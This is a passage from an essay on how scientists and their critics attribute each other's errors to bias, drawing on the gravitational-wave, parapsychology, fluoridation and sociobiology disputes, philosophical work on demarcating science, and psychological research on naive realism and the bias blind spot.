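Collins now claims less than his critics often think. He once thought he was proving that the physical world is a social construct, but by 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. He maintains that data do not settle a question in the short term while some scientists are willing to dispute the interpretation. In September 2015 a much more sensitive kind of detector registered a signal that almost everyone in the field accepted. Since then, Collins writes, physicists have been able to judge an experiment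 by its outcome, because they agree on what the outcome should be.

Weber's colleagues decided that he was wrong and that his experiments were poor, but they still treated the search for gravitational waves as scientific and went on building detectors. Scientists can thus settle a dispute by judging competence, without excluding a whole line of research from science.

### Parapsychology inside and outside the journals

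Parapsychologists, who study telepathy and other alleged psychic powers, have had a harder time. A sceptic who is sure that telepathy doesn't exist will take a positive result as proof that information leaked during the experiment, while a believer can blame a negative result on an experimenter who put the subjects off. Here the regress concerns a whole field, so the charge of incompetence can apply to everyone in it.

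In *The construction of the paranormal*, Collins and Pinch (1979) studied the tactics of parapsychologists and their opponents without asking whether paranormal powers exist. They distinguished the constitutive forum of experiments, journals and formal conferences, where scientists officially decide what is true, from the contingent forum, which includes everything else scientists do in connection with their work, such as popular writing, gossip, fundraising and joining professional bodies. Officially, nothing in the contingent forum should affect what scientists decide is true. Parapsychologists were active in both forums. They published experiments with careful statistics, and in 1969 their professional association gained affiliation with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In journals, their opponents sometimes flatly refused to believe the results, linked the field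 with the occult or suggested fraud, though one would expect to hear such arguments outside journals. Elsewhere, opponents could ridicule the field in popular articles and keep it short of money and recognition.

Flatly refusing to believe a result is sometimes reasonable. Telepathy would upset a great deal of well-tested science, so a reader may think an undetected mistake is more likely than the reported effect. But this is a judgment about probability, and a critic who presents it as a fault in the experiment should describe the fault.

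In a companion chapter, *Is anti-science not-science?*, Pinch and Collins (1979) argued against defining anti-science by a set of ideas. They looked instead at what people do in particular historical circumstances, and asked why anyone would want to call parapsychology anti-science. That question is useful for understanding the label, but answering it does not show whether the experiments were any good.

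### Fluoridation and unequal power

The fluoridation dispute concerns four matters: how far fluoride in drinking water reduces tooth decay, whether it does harm, whether adding it is ethical, and who should decide. Martin (2012), in *Controversies*, reports that each leading partisan takes the same side on all four, so none of them says that the benefit is small and the risk nil, though someone could reasonably think so. The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from studies showing that fluoride works mainly on the surface of the teeth. Opponents concluded that there was no point in swallowing it, and supporters replied that swallowing it was harmless, so the mechanism didn't matter. In Martin's view, a supporter who suggested halving the dose as a precaution would look weak to the other side.

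Some social scientists blamed opposition to fluoridation on confusion, which supporters could then use to discredit opponents. Some opponents attributed official support to aluminium companies that had waste fluoride to dispose of. Supporters could do more damage with their charge. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) reports that an invitation from the US Public Health Service led to a major sociological study based on the assumption that fluoridation was "progressive" and "rational". Other researchers wrote advice for campaigners, including an article called "How to lose a fluoridation referendum". The opponents had little comparable help. George Waldbott, a Michigan doctor, led them in the United States from the mid-1950s until his death in 1982, and his wife Edith edited their newsletter.

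An established profession can refuse to publish its critics, debate them or give them posts. Outsiders may then hold the critics' lack of positions and of papers in good journals against them. Critics can also refuse to debate, but that does the profession little harm. When Martin gave a talk about how scientists who opposed fluoridation had been suppressed, one leading supporter of fluoridation took it as proof of what Martin's study would conclude. The vitamin C dispute is a clearer example of refused publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed both negative trials from the Mayo Clinic and consistently turned down papers by Pauling and Cameron. The editors may have been right about every paper, since a good journal rejects most of what it receives. Even so, Pauling could not get his criticism of the second trial into the mainstream medical literature, so its readers saw only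 one side.

### Analysts who could not stay neutral

Scott, Richards and Martin each studied an ongoing dispute and tried to treat both sides alike. In *Captives of Controversy* they describe how they were each drawn into the disputes they studied.

Pam Scott studied a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into a new Australian animal health laboratory. Supporters of the plan called the farmers who opposed it irrational and emotional, and opponents accused the national research organization of empire-building. Scott had no stake in the dispute, but when she showed that political motives had shaped the supporters' decisions too, the farmers' groups circulated her papers and invited her to speak. One supporter of the plan called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up", Australian slang for a story made out of nothing.

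Martin wrote to 51 people in 11 countries about fluoridation, and supporters and opponents replied at similar rates. The two sides responded differently once they knew what he was doing. When he sent a draft to the 17 Australians he had interviewed, five of the six opponents sent comments, some of them quite critical. Only two of the 11 supporters answered, one to say that he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask Martin to leave out his name.

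The Linus Pauling Institute gave Evelleen Richards, who studied the dispute over vitamin C and cancer, an office, a photocopier and full access to its files. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* was too busy to see her, and the National Cancer Institute gave her one hour with a stand-in. Pauling began citing her work in lectures on what he called the Mayo Clinic "fraud". Richards eventually wrote to a government office to object to its one-sided report on the treatment, and concluded that she had become a participant in the dispute.

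Scott and colleagues conclude, as Martin did in his handbook chapter, that even-handed treatment favours the weaker side, which therefore welcomes the analyst, while the stronger side turns the analyst away. Their evidence is three first-person accounts, and two of the three writers had started with contacts among the dissenters. Supporters of fluoridation tried to discredit even Edward Groth, who examined the evidence in the early 1970s without using the sociologists' method. It seems that an analyst need only withhold full support from the established side to be treated as an opponent.

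Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, agreed with almost all of this except the conclusion. He argued that neutrality is a rule about how to do research, and that research that follows the rule can still help one side. A government may call a sociologist subversive for finding more poverty than it had admitted, but that does not make the survey biased. Sociologists who accept the label weaken their own findings. He added that an analyst accused of adopting the parapsychologists' language and assumptions, as Mulkay and two colleagues had accused Collins and Pinch of doing, can check the text and answer, but that no analyst can defend himself against the use that strangers make of his work.

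In their reply, published with Collins's comment, Martin, Richards and Scott gave three reasons why the rule fails in practice. An analyst who treats both sides alike gets documents and interviews mostly from the dissenters. An analyst who knows in advance that a method helps one side is not neutral in choosing it. And funding, careers and politics influence which methods researchers use.

The last reason is weak, because a funder's motive for paying for a survey does not show that anyone conducted it unfairly. The second confuses how someone does research with whom it helps, a mistake Collins had complained about. A judge who hears both parties helps the one that would otherwise go unheard, but she is still impartial. The first is a real difficulty, because it affects the evidence itself and not only how people receive it. Richards saw Pauling's private letters but very few of his opponents'.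 As she noted, this could even hurt Pauling, since readers would learn about his motives in detail and might suppose that the other side had none. Anyone comparing two research communities faces the same danger if only one of them talks freely.

### Whether any test separates science from the rest

A test that separates science from everything else would make all these disputes easier to judge. *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, by the philosopher Larry Laudan (1983), argues that philosophers have looked for one since antiquity and failed. Aristotle separated science from opinion by its certainty, and from craft by its knowledge of causes. Tyndall's complaint about brewers relies on the second distinction. By Aristotle's standard, medieval scholars put mathematical astronomy outside science, because astronomers made models and compared the predictions with the sky instead of deducing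 them from first principles. Galileo and Newton kept the demand for certainty but gave up the demand for ultimate causes. By the mid-nineteenth century most thinkers had given up certainty too and set science apart by its method, but they could not agree on what the method was.

Laudan thought that a useful criterion for science must classify the clear cases correctly, show that scientific beliefs are better supported by evidence, and be precise enough to apply. Ideally, it would state conditions that all sciences meet and nothing else does. Karl Popper's criterion, that a scientific theory must be one that evidence could refute, fails to do this because the claim that the Earth is flat also meets it. Evidence could refute that claim, and has. Laudan advised people to stop calling things unscientific and ask how good the evidence for them is.

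Many researchers have ignored this advice, including those who signed a 2023 letter calling a theory of consciousness pseudoscience. Among philosophers, Pigliucci describes demarcation as a live debate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that the debate revived after a volume of replies to Laudan. One obvious reply is that a concept with vague edges can still have clear cases. Laudan granted that people largely agree about those cases.

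The most convincing reply is in *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation*, which accepts that no single criterion separates science from non-science. It argues that there are several demarcation questions, which call for different considerations. This fits how exclusion happens, because a school board decides what to teach, an editor what to print, and a regulator whether to act on a warning. A regulator can decide this without a definition of science, using a distinction from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*. Precautions against an environmental hazard may be legitimate when there is valid but insufficient evidence of danger, but not when there is no valid evidence.

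### When exclusion is justified

The reasons for an exclusion should match its scope. An editor can reject a paper for a faulty method without judging the field it comes from. A school board can leave out a doctrine because the evidence is against it, without proving that its supporters are insincere. Calling a whole position unscientific requires more, and the best ground is that its defenders claim the support of evidence but won't let any result count against them. Combe gave his critics this ground when he replied to Hamilton's measurements that measurements did not apply. Weber did not give his critics the same ground, at least on calibration, where he accepted a test that went against him.

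Combe's religious and political aims were a much worse reason to exclude him. Many anatomists also had religious views, and a person's faith is not evidence about the size of a cerebellum. An accuser should also be willing to apply the same standard to his own side, for example by rejecting an ally's studies for small samples if he rejects a rival's for that reason.

A trained minority with some evidence is a different case. Waldbott, for example, published studies of allergic reactions to fluoride. Colleagues who called such a critic unscientific would not have to find a fault in his studies. People who exclude a position should therefore say what result would make them reconsider, and someone other than the position's opponents should be able to check whether that result has been found.

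## The sociobiology dispute

The two sides in the sociobiology dispute had much the same authority, whereas George Combe and George Waldbott had both argued with professions that had more authority than they did. The zoologist Edward O. Wilson and his best-known critics, the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, were all professors at Harvard, and Lewontin and Wilson had offices one above the other. Each side told the public that the other was presenting politics as science.

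### The book and the letter

Wilson, an expert on ants, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* in 1975. He defined sociobiology as the systematic study of the biological basis of all social behaviour. Most of the book's 27 chapters were about animals, and they drew on the British biologist William Hamilton's recent solution to the old puzzle of why natural selection does not remove behaviour that helps others but endangers the animal itself. For example, a bird that gives an alarm call helps its neighbours but may attract the hawk to itself. Suppose a gene makes birds more likely to call, and that calling leaves the caller with *c* fewer offspring on average but lets its relatives raise *b* more. A relative carries the same gene by descent with probability *r*, which is one half for full siblings. The gene spreads if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*. If a call leaves the caller with one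 fewer offspring and lets its siblings raise three more, the gene gains one and a half copies for each one it loses.

In the last chapter Wilson turned to humans and suggested that sex roles, aggression, morality and religion might have a partly genetic basis. The *New York Times* announced the book on its front page in May. Most behavioural biologists who reviewed it welcomed it as a survey of their literature, according to *Narrative and Interpretation in the Sociobiology Controversy*.

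Some academics in Boston were alarmed. Lewontin and Jon Beckwith, a molecular biologist at Harvard Medical School, organized what became the Sociobiology Study Group (Jumonville, 2002, *The Cultural Politics of the Sociobiology Debate*). The group joined Science for the People, an organization of radical scientists that had grown out of the anti-Vietnam War movement.

In November 1975 sixteen people, including Lewontin, Gould and Beckwith, published a letter in the *New York Review of Books* titled *Against “Sociobiology”* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975). They called Wilson the latest in a long line of "biological determinists", who explain social arrangements by biology. They wrote that such theories had helped to justify American sterilization laws and the eugenics policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers. In their view, these theories kept coming back because they gave ruling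 groups a genetic excuse for their privileges. They said Wilson's book illustrated how hard it was to separate out "the personal and social class prejudice of the researcher".

The letter also contained five numbered scientific objections. The signers said there was no evidence for the genes Wilson wrote about, such as genes for conformity or spite. They complained that his use of human terms for ants, such as "slavery" and "caste", made the human institutions look natural. They also pointed out that societies can change within a few generations, much faster than genes can. Wilson had proposed a "multiplier effect", by which small genetic changes produce large social ones, but the signers considered this pure speculation. They did not deny that human behaviour has genetic components, but they suspected that the biological universals would turn out to be things like eating and sleeping rather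 than warfare.

Daly (1975) reported in *The Second Wave Hits Wilson* that Wilson faced an hour of mostly hostile questions at a packed talk that month. Wilson replied to the letter in December with *For Sociobiology* (Wilson, 1975), which called it "an openly partisan attack" and made several points that readers could check against his book. He had written that slavery occurs only in ants and humans, and had explained how the two cases differ. His critics had also attached his sentence "The very opposite could be true" to a passage fourteen lines earlier, which made him seem to reject the view that culture has largely taken over from genes. And in October he had warned *New York Times Magazine* readers against the naturalistic fallacy of inferring that whatever exists ought to exist. Wilson had been on friendly terms with some of the signers for years but heard about the letter only three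 days before it appeared, and he called their behaviour "self-righteous vigilantism".

### The exchange in *BioScience*

In March 1976 *BioScience* printed *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism*, by the Sociobiology Study Group (1976), which now had 35 members, together with a response from Wilson. The group summed up the direct evidence for a genetic basis of human social forms as "None." It also argued that Wilson's theory could explain anything. If people are selfish, a sociobiologist credits ordinary natural selection. If they help relatives, he credits kin selection, and if they help strangers, he says that the strangers' ancestors tended to return favours. The group thought the theory could be tested only against the speed of change. Its example was Islam, which rose to supreme power in the West and declined again in fewer than thirty generations, far too quickly for natural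 selection to have caused it. The group accused Wilson of inventing the multiplier effect to escape this problem.

The group wrote that "a deeply conservative politics", not an understanding of modern evolutionary theory, leads people to see adaptation in every human custom. Elsewhere in the article, it said that it objected to the use of determinist theories to justify existing institutions, not to the motives of individual theorists. Yet a few sentences earlier, on the same page, it had accused the theorists of ideological bias, saying that determinist theories all correspond to "the socioeconomic prejudices of the writer".

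Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, answered that he agreed about rapid historical change and had never proposed a genetic explanation for it. He also did not believe in a single gene for spite, as he supposed that many genes influence such tendencies. Comparing species, he argued that nobody could raise human beings to behave like ring-tailed lemurs or hamadryas baboons, so genes must set some limits on human social behaviour. This is a good argument for some kind of human nature, but it does not show that genes explain any particular human institution.

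The two sides quoted the same page of the book in support of opposing claims. The group said that Wilson had stated as fact that genetic differences underlie cultural differences. It quoted his remark that genes "maintain a certain amount of influence" on the behavioural qualities behind cultural variation. Wilson replied that he had only said that genetic differences between populations "might predispose" them to cultural differences, and that someone should measure the effect. Both passages are in the book, but one is more cautious than the other. Wilson also exaggerated his critics' position. He wrote that they believed social behaviour to be entirely learned, though in their letter they had only suspected this.

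Wilson attributed the campaign to the critics' fear that the book's success would make their political views less acceptable. He called himself "ideologically indifferent" to how far genes determine human behaviour, and his estimate a "wholly empirical conclusion". At the end of the article, however, he drew the political conclusion that his biology should make people wary of radical social change based on utopian intuition.

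| | The Study Group on Wilson | Wilson on the Study Group |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival is doing | Defending the status quo under a claim of objectivity that "conceals political assumptions" | Judging science by its political conformity |
| Why | Class prejudice and conservative politics | Fear for their own political views |
| How the rival treats evidence | Makes up genes and selects convenient examples | Quotes the book inaccurately and out of context |
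| What harm follows | Inequality and sexism gain a scientific excuse | Intimidation replaces free inquiry |

The two sides made nearly the same charge against each other but described themselves differently. Wilson claimed to be politically indifferent. The Study Group was open about its politics, and in a later letter to The New York Review of Books its members wrote that social and political issues were at the heart of the controversy. But they claimed that their scientific objections did not depend on their politics. Gould later said that critics raised the political point because sociobiology "cascades from poor science". The dispute therefore fits the definition of mutual attribution a little loosely, since the Study Group claimed neutrality only for its scientific judgment. One reader of Science for the People, the organization's magazine, doubted even this claim, writing in 1976 that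 the group seemed to commit "the error of which it accuses Wilson".

### Ice water and spandrels

At a 1978 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington, activists poured a pitcher of ice water over Wilson and shouted, "Racist Wilson, you can't hide, we charge you with genocide!" The protesters came from the Committee Against Racism, which had called the book "dangerously racist" in a 1977 article in The Harvard Crimson. The Study Group did not go that far. Lewontin thought sociobiology was "bullshit", as Time magazine reported, but conceded that it was "not a racist doctrine". He added that any genetic determinism could encourage belief in racial superiority. According to the minutes that Jumonville read, the Study Group told the Committee in 1977 that attacking the book as racist would be "a losing tactic".

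The next major attack, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin 1979), began with the tapering spaces between the arches under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels. They hold fine mosaics but were not built for that purpose; they are a by-product of putting a dome on round arches. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are by-products too, and that the way organisms grow limits what selection can do. They accused evolutionists of dividing an animal into separate traits, inventing an adaptive story for each, and calling any trait that seemed imperfect the best compromise between competing demands. They compared this habit to the philosophy of Dr Pangloss, who thinks in Voltaire's *Candide* that this is the best of all possible worlds, and said that it rested on "faith" in natural selection.

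As Segerstråle (2000) reports in *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means*, the accused biologists objected. The zoologist Richard Dawkins said that assuming a feature is adaptive is a research tool, and that modern adaptationists would rule out many Panglossian explanations. The geneticist John Maynard Smith said that the aim was to test particular hypotheses, not to prove that nature is optimal. These are fair replies, but the assumption can still mislead, because a biologist who responds to each failed adaptive explanation by looking for another will never find out that a trait is a by-product.

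Many readers took the Spandrels paper as a political attack, including a discussant at the Royal Society symposium where Gould read it, though anyone can assess its argument without knowing its authors' politics. In 1995 another biologist called the background to the paper an "attempted intellectual lynching" of a young science. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he had written virtually all of the paper. He said it was aimed at the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not at natural selection itself.

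Wilson continued to say that the opposition was political. He called his critics "tabula rasa Marxists", and in an interview in 2000 he still described Gould and Lewontin's attack as purely ideological. His friend Bernard Davis accused Gould of "Neo-Lysenkoism", after the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who suppressed genetics with Stalin's support. The Marxist label was partly right. Lewontin's later philosophy of biology drew on Marxist ideas, and the Study Group discussed Engels. But the group's minutes also record members asking whether they should let others consider the group Marxist when some of them were not. At one meeting in 1976, each speaker explained what Marx had said about human nature, and the meeting ended without settling the question. If a critic asked for evidence of a gene, Wilson would have to provide it whether or not the critic was a Marxist.

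### Two ideas of good science

The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle followed the dispute for 25 years and interviewed many of the participants. In her article and her book, *Defenders of the Truth*, she argues that the two camps had different standards for good science, so each could sincerely find the other's work unscientific. She rejects the idea that the dispute was only about politics.

A sociobiologist can work out the alarm-call calculation without knowing where the gene is or whether anyone will ever find it. He treats the gene as provisional, derives predictions about animal behavior, and leaves the genetic details for later. Many of the critics, however, had trained in laboratories, where scientists do not talk about a gene until they can identify it. The Study Group argued that if there are no genes for conflict between parents and offspring, it makes no sense to say that natural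 selection produced the conflict. Wilson could point to no identified genes, so he failed the critics' test, though he was following normal practice in his own field. Wilson and Lewontin also differed in temperament. Wilson liked to explore messy new subjects and compared Lewontin to a sailor who hugs the coast, while Lewontin thought Wilson's project was not serious.

This explains a great deal, but the line between modellers and experimenters is less clean than Segerstråle suggests. Lewontin, who she says seemed to have a particular dislike of statistics, studied mathematical statistics at Columbia and did both theoretical and experimental work on genetic variation, according to the biographical note to his lectures *Biological Determinism* (1982). The Study Group's argument about Islam was also theoretical population genetics. The critics' more specific complaint was that Wilson treated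 each human custom as a unit with its own genes. They wrote that geneticists had long ago stopped looking for genes for kneecaps, and that a custom such as barter seemed an even less likely unit.

Segerstråle also found asymmetrical accounting for error in the dispute, and cited the biochemists studied by Gilbert and Mulkay as a similar case. Each participant, she writes, had to account for the opponent's mistaken position: "It obviously ‘could not’ be scientifically based, but ‘had to’ be influenced by ‘ideology.’" The biochemists had attributed their opponents' errors to stubbornness and career interests. Wilson and his critics had real political differences, so when they attributed each other's errors to ideology, they could seem to have discovered the cause.

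### Planters and weeders

The camps also disagreed about what scientists owe the public. Segerstråle calls most scientists "planters", who believe that their job is to produce new knowledge. They expect ordinary scientific criticism to remove their colleagues' errors in time, and they leave decisions about how society uses the results to democratic politics. "Weeders" believe that they also have a duty to root out bad science that could do harm, even in fields far from their own. Gould did this by writing. Lewontin and the British neuroscientist Steven Rose tried to refute particular claims about IQ and sociobiology. Beckwith took part in efforts to shut down a Harvard study of boys with an extra Y chromosome, which some researchers had linked to crime.

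Lewontin gave the weeders' reasons in a November 1975 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*. He said that scientists' methods were then too weak to yield lasting truths about human nature, while powerful people badly needed an excuse for the social problems they had caused. He concluded that research on the genetic control of human behaviour was bound to produce a pseudo-science that people would misuse. Weeders could point to sterilization programmes based on what had passed for the best science of the time. Many planters were astonished by the attack because they had only followed the standard practice of their fields, but the weeders were objecting to that practice itself.

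It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a claim that could ruin people's lives than for a claim about beetles, but the danger of a claim does not make it less likely to be true. Lewontin went beyond asking for more evidence. If, as he argued, the whole line of research could produce only pseudo-science until methods improved, no result Wilson could have obtained in 1975 would have counted in his favour.

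### Two Trojan horses

Segerstråle considers two readings of the dispute and compares both to the Trojan horse. In one, "politics by scientific means", someone hides a political message inside a scientific work. The critics read *Sociobiology* this way, saying Wilson had put some 500 pages about animals between two chapters about humans to disguise his real subject. Wilson denied it and said he had wanted to provoke social scientists into taking biology seriously. Biologists who saw the Spandrels paper as an attack from the left read Gould and Lewontin the same way.

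In "science by political means", scientists use a political quarrel to win attention for a scientific idea that their colleagues would otherwise ignore. Segerstråle suggests that Gould and Lewontin may have done this with their criticism of adaptation. The scandal made the subject interesting, so it was easier to get space in journals, and they could then present the scientific argument without the politics.

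Segerstråle's best evidence comes from Gould. In 1993 he wrote that most people took adaptation so much for granted that they could not imagine an alternative, and that "You can't initiate this sort of reform from within". In 1984 he had told a Science for the People meeting, "We opened up the debate by taking a strong position." He said scientists would keep quiet until there was some legitimacy for expressing contrary opinions. Lewontin told the same meeting that the "brouhaha" over sociobiology had been good for biology. Segerstråle considers the same interpretation for Wilson, since some biologists told her in 1981 that he had wanted to "make a splash". She finds this less convincing, because his book would probably have sold well without a scandal.

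Segerstråle believes that both sides pursued moral and scientific aims together. Wilson hoped that evolutionary biology would supply an alternative to religion, including "a genetically accurate and therefore completely fair code of ethics". Gould and Lewontin worried that talk of perfect adaptation would persuade ordinary people that society was already arranged for the best. British scientists such as Dawkins and Maynard Smith usually kept their science and their values apart. Wilson's plan for a code of ethics is hard to reconcile with his claim to be indifferent, and her account fits the documents better than either side's account of itself.

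### What Gould's remarks can show about his motives

Gould's remarks are weaker evidence than they first appear. He made the 1984 remark nine years after the letter, to an audience from the organization behind the campaign, who would have been glad to hear that the campaign had helped science. He may have meant the debate about human nature when he referred to "the debate", and Segerstråle writes only that he "seems" to mean the one about adaptation. The 1993 remark, from an essay about the Spandrels paper, helps explain why he borrowed from architecture and Voltaire, but not why he signed the letter in 1975. Interviews and later recollections show how people wanted to describe their motives, and sometimes what they had come to believe about them.

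Documents from the time are more useful. In the *BioScience* article, the Study Group had already said that evolutionary geneticists were deeply split over the importance of adaptation, and that an organ may change only because its development is linked to that of another. So the scientific criticism was in print, next to the political criticism, three years before the Spandrels paper. This makes it likely that the critics cared about adaptation from early on, but it counts against the claim that they planned to hide the scientific argument until the scandal had prepared the way for it.

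Another difficulty is that, according to Jumonville's figures, Beckwith and the chemist Joseph Alper each attended 53 meetings between June 1976 and March 1980, while Lewontin attended 11 and Gould six. The figures begin seven months after the letter, so they may miss the period when the two evolutionists were most active. Even so, the people who did most of the work were chemists, physicists and molecular biologists, who had nothing to gain from a new theory of adaptation. Segerstråle acknowledges this, but her article is mainly about Wilson, Lewontin and Gould and explains little about why the others took part.

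The campaign may also have discouraged some of the criticism that Gould said it made possible. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr told Segerstråle that several authors had shelved scientific critiques of Wilson because they did not want to support a political attack, as Turney (2000) notes in *Veritable origins or specious?*, a review of her book. Maynard Smith said an hour or two with Lewontin or Gould turned him into a real sociobiologist, and an hour or two with Wilson made him wildly hostile to sociobiology.

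### Whether Segerstråle is too even-handed

The biologist Paul Gross, in his review of *Defenders of the Truth*, praised Segerstråle's "exemplary fairness" but thought she played down false charges she had documented. He compared the Study Group's preparations to a show trial. Harris (2001), also reviewing the book, reported Segerstråle's view that most people on both sides had honourable intentions, but found the critics' tactics disheartening. He mentioned that opponents of sociobiology had sent letters to a journal in the name of a nonexistent academic. Turney wanted Segerstråle to say which of her many factors mattered most, and his own choice was "more political than scientific".

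Gross has the better case on conduct. In its minutes for April 1977, the group described its chief function, besides educating itself, as producing "ideological weapons to counteract and delegitimate sociobiology". A member later wrote in Science for the People that everyone in the group agreed that it was important to erode academic support for the field. Wilson and Davis used harsh language too, but neither Segerstråle nor Jumonville describes an organized campaign by them to discredit the critics. The minutes also show some restraint within the group. When a member drafted a paper in 1977 arguing that Wilson's book was implicitly racist, the physicist Freda Salzman objected that the book contained no racial stereotyping.

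Turney was concerned that claims about biological limits on behaviour comfort reactionaries, whatever their author intends. As examples, he named writers who used biology to explain why men do no housework or why women meet a glass ceiling in companies. He did not blame Wilson for their arguments, but he thought Wilson had helped to create the climate in which they published. That is plausible, though he offered no evidence that they would have written anything different if Wilson had left out his last chapter.

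The Study Group conflated this charge about effects with a charge about motives, which looks much weaker. Jumonville describes Wilson as a liberal who admired Franklin Roosevelt's politics and later moved to the centre. In 1978 Wilson wrote that quotas and education could give women a more equal position, and that society should not deny gay people their civil rights. Someone with these views could still write a book that conservatives find useful.

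Jumonville explains the quarrel by connecting it with the culture war in the humanities, where older liberals stressed what all people share and younger radicals stressed the differences between groups. He suggests that Wilson's critics attacked him because he denied that ethnic groups had significant differences to preserve. Part of his evidence is that Gould praised variation in nature in words that a literature professor might have used about culture. This evidence is weak, since any palaeontologist has scientific reasons to write about variation. The minutes Jumonville quotes are full of worries about racism and sexism, which are simpler explanations of the group's anger.

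Segerstråle also thinks the dispute did some good by making the public and political leaders more alert to genetic discrimination. She notes that Bill Clinton and Tony Blair both called for legal protection against it when scientists announced their progress on the human genome in June 2000. Her evidence is mainly that these calls came after the dispute. Gross replied that the fight had damaged public understanding of science.

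One can accept that both camps believed in their science and still judge their conduct differently. People still write about the dispute as though this were impossible. In *Sociobiology on Trial* (2025), the journalist Peggy Sastre called the critics "witch hunters" and said that scientists had joined them for fear that sociobiology would discredit their own "flimsy theories". She also wrote that the 1975 letter avoided any discussion of methods or mechanisms. But one of the letter's five numbered objections was to the multiplier effect, the mechanism by which Wilson thought small genetic changes could transform a society.

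## Why people see bias in those who disagree with them

Wilson and his critics blamed each other's errors on politics. Social psychologists have found that students do much the same when they disagree about a grading policy or a war. In these experiments, people often saw bias in an opponent when they knew little about him except that he disagreed.

### Naive realism

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward traced this tendency to an assumption they called naive realism. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes its three parts.

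1. I see objects, events and political issues as they really are.
2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will see them as I do.
3. If someone sees them differently, the reason must lie in that person, because the facts themselves led me to my view.

People tend to feel that they see things as they are, though few would defend this as a theory. Someone who knows that the brain constructs colours can still feel that a lemon is simply yellow, and people feel in much the same way that a welfare bill is simply good or bad. Ichheiser wrote in 1949 that when others disagree, people blame "some basic intellectual and moral defect" in them.

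According to Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, people first ask whether a dissenter lacks some essential information. If he has it and still disagrees, they conclude that he is either unreasonable or biased, and if he is plainly intelligent, they are more likely to decide he is biased. In the economists' case, Brandt began by telling Adler that her file listed some workers twice. Once she had corrected the file and still disagreed, he could no longer suppose that she didn't know about the duplicates. If this account is right, sharing data can make a charge of bias more likely, because it rules out the kinder explanation that the other side lacks information. Researchers who have read each other's papers may have ruled it out before they start arguing.

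Naive realists overlook other explanations for disagreement. They may be wrong, the evidence may support more than one reading, or the two people may have different standards of evidence, as Wilson and Lewontin did when they argued about genes that nobody had identified.

Pronin cites two studies of American students that fit this account. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, students considered possible responses to terrorism, and they saw more bias in a fellow student the further that student's view was from their own. Students who opposed the invasion of Iraq also thought the president was more influenced by self-interest than students who supported it did. Both findings are correlations, and the causation in the second could be reversed, since someone who already thinks a president is self-interested has a reason to oppose his war.

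People sometimes notice that personal experience has shaped their own side's views, but they tend to regard that experience as a source of insight, as Merton's Insiders did.

### The bias blind spot

People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross tested it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) with three surveys and two other studies. The surveys described eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure, or reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The researchers called each one an "effect" or "tendency" to avoid putting people off.

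In one survey, 24 Stanford students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. This gap might only have reflected a belief that Stanford students were cleverer than other people, so the next year 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves directly against the average traveller there that day, and they also claimed to be less biased.

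The reported test statistics imply standardized gaps (the average gap divided by its standard deviation across participants) of about 1.7, 0.85 and 0.4. The airport survey used a different kind of scale, so its figure is not strictly comparable, but the two student surveys suggest that people are more generous to those they know. In the first survey, students also rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American. If the same applies to research, scientists may see close colleagues, as well as themselves, as less biased than other researchers.

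The students admitted to some bias, rating themselves on average slightly above the point labelled "somewhat". A researcher can therefore sincerely say that everyone has biases, himself included, and still have a blind spot.

The two further studies tested whether people would recognise a bias just after showing it. In one, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and said how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said they had overrated themselves, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. Some of the 79 probably were better than average, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

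In the other study, 20 pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenters randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low score, then asked both whether the test was valid. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought more of the test than the low scorer did. The experimenters described this bias to them and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion. On a seven-point scale, students in these 15 pairs rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57.

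This is modest evidence. The gap came almost entirely from high-scoring students, who thought their partners were making excuses. Low-scoring students rated themselves and their partners about the same. When the experimenters asked instead whether the opinions showed a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was not statistically significant.

A blind spot could mean that people deny their own biases, that they exaggerate other people's, or both. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe studies that support different answers. In one, Epley and Dunning asked students to predict how they and their peers would respond to a charity drive. The students expected self-interest to affect their peers more than themselves. They were broadly right about their peers but underestimated its effect on themselves. In another, Miller and Ratner found that people overestimated how much money would influence other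 people's willingness to give blood. Like the students, the biochemists may have judged their rivals' biases accurately while underestimating their own.

### The introspection illusion

People usually don't notice when bias distorts their judgment. A doctor who accepts a gift from a drug company and then prescribes its drug may remember thinking only about the patient. If she looks for bias in her own thinking, she will find good medical reasons and conclude that the gift made no difference. When a colleague accepts a gift and prescribes the drug, she sees those actions but not the colleague's thoughts. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this misplaced faith in one's own introspection the introspection illusion.

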